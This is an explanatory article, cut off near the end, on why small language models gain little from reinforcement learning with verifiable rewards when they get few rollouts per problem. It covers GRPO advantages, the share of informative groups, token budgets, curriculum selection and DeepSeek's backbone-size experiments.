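# Why small language models struggle with reinforcement learning on few rollouts, and what backbone capacity is needed

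## How a language model learns from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. Mathematics and programming are the usual domains because a program can compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer and run code on test cases.

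A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This sets its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. A small model is one with relatively few parameters, and a "1.5B" model has 1.5 billion. Developers then usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes after these stages and trains the model on its own attempts instead of supplied solutions, so a model that rarely solves a problem produces little useful training data.

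The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a plain function. For grade-school arithmetic problems, the function extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer. For instructions with checkable constraints, each type of constraint has its own function to test it.

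### One training step

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a repeated loop of generating, evaluating and updating. For example, one prompt in the current batch might be "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The model generates G separate attempts, where G is the group size, here 8. Each attempt, called a rollout, is a complete response that includes the reasoning, any calls to tools such as a search engine, and the final answer. The rollouts differ because the model samples each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

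A checker then extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the reference answer, 24, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is the outcome reward. The checker does not grade the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

Suppose two of the eight rollouts arrive at 24. The update should make those two likelier and the other six less likely, and the remaining question is by how much. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for RLVR, settles this by comparing each rollout with the rest of its group. For rollout i with reward r_i, it computes an advantage:

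A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the G rewards in the group. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout receives +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A gradient step then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of text with a positive advantage and lower that of text with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

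GRPO applies the same advantage A_i to every token of a rollout, as the notation in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. It therefore cannot identify which line of a correct solution mattered. Instead, it relies on useful steps appearing more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones over many groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes larger advantages, which matters for weak models. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, whereas if four are correct, each gets +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO therefore favours questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Some researchers remove the division for this reason, but then a rare success on a hard problem, which may be the most instructive rollout in the batch, counts for less. Even with the division,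 groups with few successes or few failures carry a weaker signal overall. The absolute advantages add up to 8 when four of eight rollouts succeed and to about 5.3 when one does. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) proved that with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty (explained below), the spread of rewards within a group limits how large its gradient can be.

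### Clipping and the KL penalty

Two further terms keep the update from going too far. Clipping compares the probability that the model now gives a piece of text with the probability it gave when it generated that text, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a fixed range. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.8B model with the common range of 0.2. With this setting, a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a wrong one stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a value of 10 for its reasoning model, and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one risks instability.

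The KL penalty (named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) lowers the training objective as the model's token probabilities diverge from those of a reference copy. It helps keep the model from losing its general language ability as it is trained for reward. Jayadas and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference throughout, while DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. According to Jiang and colleagues, several recent variants of GRPO omit the penalty.

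Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 as a form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less memory and compute. PPO evaluates each rollout using a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained, and Jayadas and colleagues estimate that removing it saves roughly half the memory and compute. GRPO instead compares each rollout with its group. This comparison is less reliable when the group is small, so GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO runs do.

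The algorithm is still the usual default. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto choice for RLVR, and *SpeCal* (November 2026), a paper on training without labelled answers, still builds on it.

### Kinds of backbone

The backbone is the pretrained model that reinforcement learning starts from. Its capacity depends on its parameter count and on what it learned in earlier training. Four kinds of backbone are in common use, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which supplies many of the small models used in this research, includes all four.

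A base model has only been pretrained, so it continues text and has not yet been trained to answer questions in a set format. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from such a model the "cold-start" regime, in which the model has to learn the form of an answer and the reasoning at the same time, from the reward alone. An instruct model has been trained further, usually with SFT and then some reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and give orderly responses.

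A maths-specialised model is a general model pretrained further on mathematical text. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes training the general Qwen2.5 base models on more than one trillion additional tokens of web pages, books, code and synthetic problems. The resulting models have base and instruct versions at 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters. A distilled reasoning model is trained to imitate the long worked solutions of a much stronger model. The best-known small one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was built from the 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math model.

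These differences can outweigh a large difference in parameters. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 7B maths-specialised base model of Yang and colleagues scored 55.4, while the previous-generation, general-purpose Qwen2-72B, with ten times the parameters, scored 51.1. Models of equal size can differ even more. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two 1.5B backbones before any reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, the instruct model scored 4.00% and the distilled model 20.83%. The exact figures are not very reliable because the exam has only 30 problems and Zhu and colleagues left out a few when testing the distilled model. But the gap is large, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the distilled model higher, at 28.9%. On grade-school problems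 the two backbones were much closer, at 72.99% and 77.73%.

The model that RLVR starts from affects the final result as well as the initial score. *Tulu 3* compared RLVR on an SFT model with RLVR on a stronger version of that model that had also received preference training. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the weaker model had to move further from its original behaviour, and stronger starting models usually did better on test problems.

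It is not always clear whether a backbone was distilled. Jayadas and colleagues declined to call their Qwen3.5-0.8B model distilled because they found no primary source on how Alibaba produced the small Qwen3.5 models.

### The rollout budget

A training run's rollout budget is the amount of text it can generate. The budget consists of the number of rollouts per prompt, the number of tokens each rollout may use, and the total number of rollouts over the run. The runs below give an idea of the range. Their totals are the number of training steps times the rollouts per step.

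| Backbone | Rollouts per prompt | Token limit per rollout | Total rollouts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 16 | 32,768, later 65,536 | about 5.3 million | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 8 | 2,048 | about 1 million | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8 | 8,192 | about 300,000 | Zhu and colleagues |

The token limit and the number of training steps compete for the same compute. Zhu and colleagues gave the distilled model, which writes long solutions, four times the token limit of the instruct model but less than a third of the training steps. The token limit matters because a rollout that reaches it before stating an answer earns no reward, however promising its reasoning. When DeepSeek doubled the limit late in its run, response length and accuracy both jumped.

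Rollouts are limited because generating them usually takes longer than the gradient step. Zhu and colleagues timed both operations at 1.5B parameters, with a batch size of 128 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Generating rollouts took 319.80 seconds on average, 8.91 times as long as the 35.91 seconds for the forward and backward pass that computes the gradient. During generation, the model must finish each token before starting the next and reread its parameters from memory each time, so memory speed limits the speed of generation. In the gradient pass, the whole text already exists, so the processors can work on all its tokens in parallel.

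That ratio covers only two operations under a generous token limit, and the share of a whole run spent on generation varies. With the same size of model, Jiang and colleagues found that generation took at least 50% of training time, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms. Response length seems to account for much of the variation. When the 8B version of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a model for Cantonese, was trained, generation took 37% of the time in a first stage of reinforcement learning that used little compute, and 80.8% in the RLVR stage that followed, where the reasoning grew much longer. The RLVR stage used 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 327 for the continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together.

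Reusing old rollouts does little to reduce this expense, because each update changes the model and its earlier attempts no longer represent what it would write. Standard training therefore generates a fresh set at every step. Jiang and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain batch size, generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. Going from 8 rollouts per prompt to 64 would therefore make generation, the largest expense, take about eight times as long. This expense limits academic groups. Jayadas and colleagues, for example, used 5 rollouts per prompt and paid $120 to $140 for each full run on rented processors, and that cost determined how long they trained.

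### What the backbone has to supply

With so few attempts per prompt, much depends on the success rate p, the probability that one rollout on a given prompt is correct. A model may be able to solve a problem and still fail to do so within the attempts it gets. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the distilled 1.5B model solved 29.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 79.8% with 64 attempts each, where one correct attempt was enough (pass@64). Many of these problems would yield a correct rollout in a group of 64 but often none in a group of 5.

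Yang and colleagues had already applied a similar idea when training Qwen2.5-Math. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight responses to each problem and kept only the problems with two to five correct responses. They dropped problems with fewer than two because, they wrote, the model "lacks the fundamental capability to learn from them". The rule shows that practitioners were familiar with this difficulty by 2024, but it does not establish that training on the discarded problems would have failed.

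Jayadas and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a smaller model with less probability on the behaviour the reward is meant to select, so reinforcement learning has less to strengthen, although better pretraining in newer generations partly makes up for this. On this view, parameter count matters mainly through its effect on what the model samples, and a weak backbone might still learn with enough attempts. The general claim is that RLVR needs a backbone that already produces correct and varied attempts within the number of samples allowed.

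## Why a group of attempts with no correct answer teaches nothing

RLVR needs a backbone that already solves some problems because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. GRPO's update for a prompt is the sum, over its attempts, of each attempt's advantage multiplied by the direction in parameter space that makes that attempt more probable. Here that sum is zero, so the attempts leave the model unchanged. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for any group with equal rewards, including one in which all eight attempts succeed.

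Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 does not help, because the mean then falls to −1 too. The model also does not learn to avoid its eight wrong answers, because GRPO never compares one prompt's group with another's. The proof covers only the part of the update that depends on the reward. A KL penalty, if the run uses one, still acts on a zero-reward group, but it only pulls the model back toward the reference copy.

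### How often a group is informative

An informative group contains at least one correct and at least one wrong rollout. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The remaining cases are the informative ones:

P(informative) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

Cai and colleagues show that this probability is highest at p = 1/2 and is close to G × p when p is small. The table gives this probability for groups of eight. The last column gives the number of attempts n needed for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to reach 95%.

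| Success rate p | Informative groups at G = 8 | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 5 |

As p falls, the share of informative groups drops sharply only once p is already low. A fall from 0.3 to 0.1 removes less than half of the informative groups, but each further tenfold fall removes roughly 90% of those that remain. At p = 0.001, the model would need about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, on the same problem to get one informative group on average. The formula is symmetric, so 57% of groups are informative whether the model solves a problem 10% or 90% of the time.

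A single zero-reward group is weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. For eight failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 31%.

### One success among seven failures

When a group does contain a rare success, that one rollout dominates the update. With m correct rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one −√(m/(G − m)). For one success in eight, this gives +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. The seven failures together weigh exactly as much as the one success, so half of the total weight rests on a single piece of text. (Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses that version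 and gets +2.475 and −0.354.)

Reinforcing a rollout is useful if its reasoning is sound, but GRPO reinforces it just as strongly if it contains a guess or a mistake that happened to cancel out. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping does little to prevent this, because it limits how far the model's probabilities may move, not the size of the advantage.

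Guessing can make a group informative even when the model cannot solve the problem. Wang and colleagues sorted about 7,400 training problems from MATH by the form of their answers and found that 24% have a whole number between −10 and 10 as the answer. On these problems, a model that picks a number in that range at random is right one time in 21. By the formula above, about 32% of groups of eight such guesses would be informative. Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice questions. If a model can reason its way to the answer 5% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random, only about 17% of its correct rollouts come from reasoning.

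To test whether this does harm, Wang and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same weight, however rare it was in its group, and trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model with 16 rollouts per prompt. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 36.6%, against 34.2% with GRPO. The largest gains came on multiple-choice tests, while accuracy on MATH-500, which has free-form answers, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. One of the multiple-choice gains, from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics questions, amounts to four more correct answers on a 64-question test. Extra weight on rare successes seems to help when a success is hard to reach by luck and to hurt when it is easy, which fits the arithmetic, though the evidence is modest.

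### How model size changes the signal

On hard problems, a smaller model usually has a lower success rate, so it gets less signal from the same number of rollouts. Suppose a larger backbone solves a problem 10% of the time and a smaller one 1% of the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, about 57% of the larger model's groups contain a correct answer, compared with 7.7% of the smaller model's, so the larger model gets more than seven times as many useful groups.

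Koyluoglu measured the effect on DeepScaleR, a pool of about 38,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Each untrained model attempted each problem eight times.

| Backbone | No attempt correct | All eight correct | Total with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | at least 45% | at most 17% | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34% | 17% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | about 25% | about 27% | about 52% |

The split for the 0.6B model follows from Koyluoglu's remark that the entire increase in its share of uninformative problems over the 1.7B model consists of problems it never solved. The 4B row comes from a curve that Koyluoglu fitted to that model's results. The total share of uninformative problems is almost the same for the 1.7B and 4B models, but for the 4B model these are mostly problems it has already mastered, while for the smaller models they are mostly problems they still need to learn.

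Larger groups recover some of this signal, but slowly. While the 1.7B model trained on randomly chosen prompts, 62% of groups were uninformative with 4 rollouts per prompt, and 31% still were with 32. Most of the problems that produce these groups have success rates very close to 0 or 1, so a few more attempts make little difference.

Kwon, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoDistill-GRPO*, trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO on the MATH dataset and plotted the fraction of accuracy rewards that were zero. The fraction was higher for the 1.5B model. They attribute this to the small model's limited capacity and conclude that the sparse rewards made it learn more slowly.

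However, GRPO improved the two models by almost the same amount, even though the 1.5B model had more failures. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 1.5B model gained 14.5 percentage points, from 32.6% to 47.1%, and the 7B model gained 15.1 points, from 42.8% to 57.9%. MATH may have been easy enough for the 1.5B model to still get many informative groups. Before training, it already scored 55% on the MATH500 test set, so it probably produced correct answers to many of the training problems too. The 55% score does not show how many groups were informative, though, because it can combine problems that the model nearly always solves with others that it almost never solves. Model size should matter much more on a training set where the smaller model's success rate is 1% or less on most problems.

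*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every rollout failed at successive checkpoints of two GRPO variants, and a higher share went with lower performance. That correlation would appear even if zero-reward groups did no harm, because a better model fails fewer problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the share also depends on the algorithm. On grade-school mathematics, a 360M model trained with an objective that gives harder prompts more weight produced at least one correct rollout on more of the training problems than it did with GRPO.

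### How long each attempt may be

The success rate also depends on the token limit. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this with a single ratio, the relative budget:

ξ = H / E[T]

H is the maximum number of tokens in one rollout. T is the number of tokens the backbone generates before it first reaches a correct solution, and E[T] is the average of T. If a model needs 400 tokens on average and the limit is 600, ξ is 600/400 = 1.5.

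H is the length of each attempt and does not depend on the number of attempts. A run with 4 rollouts per prompt has the same ξ as a run with 64 if their token limits are equal. A large ξ therefore does not make up for a small group when the model's reasoning is usually wrong, and a large group helps little if nearly every rollout reaches the token limit.

The theory divides training into three regimes:

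- **Deficient (ξ far below 1).** Few rollouts finish in time, and the number of rollouts that guarantees an improvement grows explosively. If the chance of finishing in time falls 100-fold, that number rises roughly 1,000-fold.
- **Balanced (ξ near 1).** Successes and failures are both common, and each rollout teaches the most.
- **Ample (ξ far above 1).** Learning remains stable, but each step improves the model less, and the number of rollouts needed for a guaranteed improvement grows at least in proportion to ξ.

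These results rest on assumptions that leave out much of the small-model problem. Wachi and colleagues consider only problems with finite E[T], which the backbone would solve given enough tokens. They also assume a reward that favours early solutions. A rollout that reaches the answer at token T gets H − T + 1, so with a limit of H = 600, a solution after 200 tokens gets 401 and one after 500 tokens gets 101. Ordinary RLVR gives both a 1. Wachi and colleagues list extending their results to right-or-wrong rewards as an open problem.

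The difference could change the best value of ξ. In one version of the theory, a problem requires K separate insights, and T follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. With K = 5, the chance of finishing in time is 11% at ξ = 0.5, 56% at ξ = 1 and 97% at ξ = 2. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, about 60%, 99% and 21% of groups, respectively, would be informative. At ξ = 2, most groups would consist of eight correct rollouts and teach nothing, whereas a reward for speed would still separate fast solutions from slow ones. By this calculation, the best ξ for ordinary RLVR would be closer to 1 than to 2 for problems the model reliably solves given enough room.

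Wachi and colleagues tested the theory first by sampling 100 solutions to each of 20 problems from three models of 3B to 4B parameters, and calculating what rewards different token limits would have produced. The learning signal was negligible below ξ = 0.8, rose sharply around 1 and was strongest between about 1.5 and 2.0. They then trained two of the models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for 500 steps at different token limits and with four rollouts per prompt. Accuracy was negligible at very low ξ, rose steeply as ξ approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. They recommend setting ξ between 1.5 and 2.0.

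This is good evidence that a token limit shorter than the model's typical solution ruins training, but much weaker evidence about backbones that fail because they reason badly. In the first test, Wachi and colleagues estimated E[T] from correct solutions only. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and needs 200 tokens when it does. With a limit of 400 tokens, its ξ by that measure would be 2, which is in the recommended range, but 92% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. The experiments also included no model below 3B.

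### Choosing problems at the edge of competence

If informative groups are most common at p = 1/2, training should concentrate on problems that the model solves about half the time. Researchers call this region the edge of competence. In an experiment by Bae and colleagues (2025), summarised by Wachi and colleagues, training worked best when the run kept selecting problems with a success rate of about 50%. GRPO does some of this selection by itself. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the algorithm as a natural curriculum, because only problems at the boundary of the model's ability affect the update. But the run still spends compute generating rollouts for all the other problems.

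The simplest remedy is to filter the problems once, before training. Yang and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-Math, keeping only the problems with two to five correct answers in eight attempts. With so few attempts, the filter makes many errors. It would drop a problem with a true success rate of 10% 81% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% half the time. The selection also is not updated as the model improves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead generates rollouts first, discards the uninformative groups and generates more until the batch is full. This keeps the selection matched to the model's current ability but uses compute on rollouts that are then discarded.

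Koyluoglu's method tries to predict which problems will be informative before generating training rollouts. It sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, it estimates how much rewards vary within each bin and draws mostly from the bins where they vary most. With Qwen3-1.7B and eight prompts of eight rollouts per step, the share of uninformative groups fell from 46% to 11%. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 37.5% to 42.3%, compared with 40.2% for random selection. DAPO reached about the same accuracy as the new method but generated 2.1 times as many rollouts. With Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 27.1% with the new method and to 25.7% with random selection.

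For a single run, the savings are smaller than they look. Sorting the problems into bins took 303,760 rollouts, about 19 times the 16,000 used for training, although later runs on the same problems can reuse the bins.

Koyluoglu tested a method that chooses problems by difficulty, using ten combinations of prompts per step and rollouts per prompt. Across these combinations, the share of uninformative groups that the method removed did not correlate with the accuracy it gained. The gains came mostly from problems that the model could already solve sometimes and learned to solve consistently. The share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was no higher than with random selection (75.0% against 75.5%). The method rarely selected from the 34% of problems that the untrained model had never solved. Choosing problems by difficulty therefore reduces wasted training on a weak backbone,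 but only by setting aside the problems the backbone cannot solve.

### Where the simple formula misleads

The formula assumes that the reward depends only on the final answer. Many runs also reward format, which can create a signal where the formula gives none. For their Qwen models, Kwon and colleagues gave up to 1 point for the correct markers around the reasoning and the answer, and 1 point for a correct answer. Suppose the trainer adds the two, and all eight answers are wrong, but one follows the format perfectly while the others ignore it. That wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65. The format reward can also remove a signal. If the only correct rollout ignores the format and the seven wrong ones follow it perfectly, all eight earn 1 point, and the correct answer has no effect.

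Partial credit also makes ties rare. When Koyluoglu trained a financial research agent on scores from a detailed rubric, all rollouts received the same reward in only 1.1% of groups. But small differences in score can carry too much weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A rollout that scores 0.1 among seven zeros gets the same advantage as a fully correct answer among seven failures.

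A group with both right and wrong rollouts may still miss the solution most worth learning. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) derives the chance that a group has this mix but no example of a particular rare kind of correct solution. If 28% of a model's rollouts solve a problem by a common method and 2% by a rare one, the chance is 79% for a group of eight. In those groups, the update strengthens the common method and may weaken the rare one.

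Finally, the formula treats each problem separately, but every update changes parameters that all problems share. A model can therefore improve on a problem that gave it no signal if it learned something relevant from others. In Koyluoglu's runs with eight prompts per step, training used at most 2,000 of the 37,970 problems over 250 steps, yet accuracy rose on test problems that the model never saw in training. Koyluoglu also cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of distinct queries went from equal rewards across attempts to mixed rewards during a run with Qwen3-1.7B.

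Transfer to the hardest problems is less certain. After training, the 1.7B model solved about 36 of the 500 test problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts before. But two runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so Koyluoglu attributes most of these gains to sampling luck.

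## DeepSeek's runs at 7B, 16B and 32B parameters

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning needs a backbone of a certain size comes from DeepSeek. While developing R1, its researchers tried backbones of five sizes, and the two smallest failed to improve, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025).

### The failed runs

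DeepSeek began with 7B and 16B models, using the AIME as its main test of progress. Neither model made "meaningful improvements". Their answers grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and they were not correct more often. The researchers then saw substantial gains with a 32B model, a 230B model and the 671B DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the largest model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and they advised others to test it with "sufficiently large and expressive models".

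The five sizes are not directly comparable. The 7B and 32B models are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, uses 37B of its 671B. DeepSeek did not name the 16B model that failed, but elsewhere in the *Nature* supplement it mentions a 16B mixture-of-experts model that uses only 2.4B per token. If that was the model, it did less computation per token than the 7B one.

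DeepSeek also left out most of the details needed to explain the failures, including the 7B model's name and both models' AIME scores, number of training steps, group size and token limit. It did not report how many groups contained no correct answer, so readers cannot confirm that a lack of correct rollouts caused the failures. The repetition suggests that something else contributed as well. Zero-reward groups alone would have left these models unchanged, so they must have received some signal. Part of it could have come from format, since DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero (the 671B model trained by reinforcement learning alone) gave correct formatting the same weight as a correct answer.

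GRPO may have encouraged the long, repetitive answers. The original formula averages each rollout's update over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as strongly per token as a wrong answer of 500. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this pushes a model towards longer wrong answers. When they trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. Removing both the averaging and the division by the standard deviation made the wrong answers much shorter. A weak backbone produces more wrong answers, so this bias should affect it more.

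Short pretraining texts are another possible cause. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models on passages of at most about 4,000 tokens, according to Yang and colleagues, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero at least 32,768 tokens per rollout. A model trained on few coherent texts of that length may struggle to generate one. DeepSeek did not report testing either explanation.

### A 7B model that did improve

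In the same supplement, DeepSeek reports training Qwen2-Math-7B with reinforcement learning for about 10,000 update steps, which seems to have improved it a great deal. The resulting model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruct version and 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B as the backbone because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included the worked reasoning of such models.

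The comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning added, because DeepSeek started from the base model and did not report its score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the next generation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with ten random seeds. The base model averaged 20.7% on the 2024 AIME and the instruct version 15.7%. If the base version of Qwen2-Math also outscored the instruct version, reinforcement learning added less than the 14 points between 7.9% and 22.3%.

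The result on the 2025 AIME is more convincing because the model could not have memorised the answers. The backbone came out before the exam, and DeepSeek took its mathematical training problems only from competitions held before 2023. Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero scored 18.1% and the instruct version 4.6%.

Several differences could explain why this 7B model improved and the earlier one did not:

- **Maths pretraining.** Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen2-7B on about 700 billion tokens of mathematical text, including question-and-answer pairs written by a 72B model. DeepSeek did not say whether its earlier 7B model had any such training.
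- **Run length.** If DeepSeek used the same settings as in its 32B run, with 512 rollouts per step, 10,000 steps amount to about 5.1 million rollouts. That is about five times as many as Zhu and colleagues used for their 1.5B instruct model. The length of the failed runs is unknown.
- **Prompt format.** Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when given only the question. With the prompt that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it solved none. A mismatch like this would leave the backbone with almost no correct rollouts at the start. However, in their experiments with the 1.5B version, reinforcement learning largely made up the difference when the training problems were varied enough.

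It is also possible that the two accounts describe the same backbone. DeepSeek compared Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero with other small or non-reasoning models, and its 22.3% is a success by that standard. The researchers may not have considered it a meaningful improvement next to R1-Zero's 77.9%.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation at 32B

DeepSeek also compared two ways of training the same 32B backbone, Qwen2.5-32B-Base. It trained one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions, or more than five million rollouts in total. It trained the other by distillation, fine-tuning the backbone on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its strongest reasoning model.

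On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% and the distilled model scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led on the other three benchmarks in the comparison, including LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 57.2% to 40.2%, and MATH-500, by a smaller margin of 94.3% to 91.6%. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone was still about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, which scored 50.0% on the AIME.

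DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models as well:

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

Size clearly affects these scores, especially between 1.5B and 14B. But the scores also show that a 7B model has enough parameters to solve AIME problems and use long reasoning. Even the distilled 1.5B model scored higher on the 2024 AIME than Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, which has almost five times as many parameters. Part of that lead may come from the 1.5B model's newer backbone, Qwen2.5-Math. Still, the results suggest that Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero's difficulty was in discovering good solutions through its own attempts, since a model of that size can learn them from examples.

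DeepSeek calls distillation economical, but that is true only if a strong teacher already exists. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, 41,000 to train R1 and 5,000 to create training data. The 25.6-point gap at 32B was therefore not measured with equal compute for the two methods.

DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, though it wrote that doing so "could substantially boost model performance". Other groups soon tried it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists three models trained by reinforcement learning from the distilled 7B model, with reported AIME 2024 scores of 59.1%, 63.6% and 69.8%, up from 55.5%. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the 59.1% model, Light-R1-7B-DS, and found a much smaller gain. It scored 53.0% and the distilled model scored 52.3%, a difference far smaller than the variation between random seeds.

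Reinforcement learning can raise the 32B backbone's score above 47.0%. *DAPO* (2025) used the same backbone and reached only 30% with plain GRPO. After five changes to the algorithm and the treatment of overlong answers, the score rose to 50%, in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. The last change, discarding uninformative groups, gave the largest increase, from 42% to 50%. Because the recipe alone can change one backbone's score by 20 points, a failure with one recipe is weak evidence about the backbone itself.

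### Later 7B runs from base models

In 2025, two groups trained 7B base models by reinforcement learning and reported scores well above that of Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero.

Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using their modified GRPO on the harder problems in MATH. The run took 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They reported a score of 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, up from 16.7% with the same prompt before training. An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote some of the mathematical text used to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

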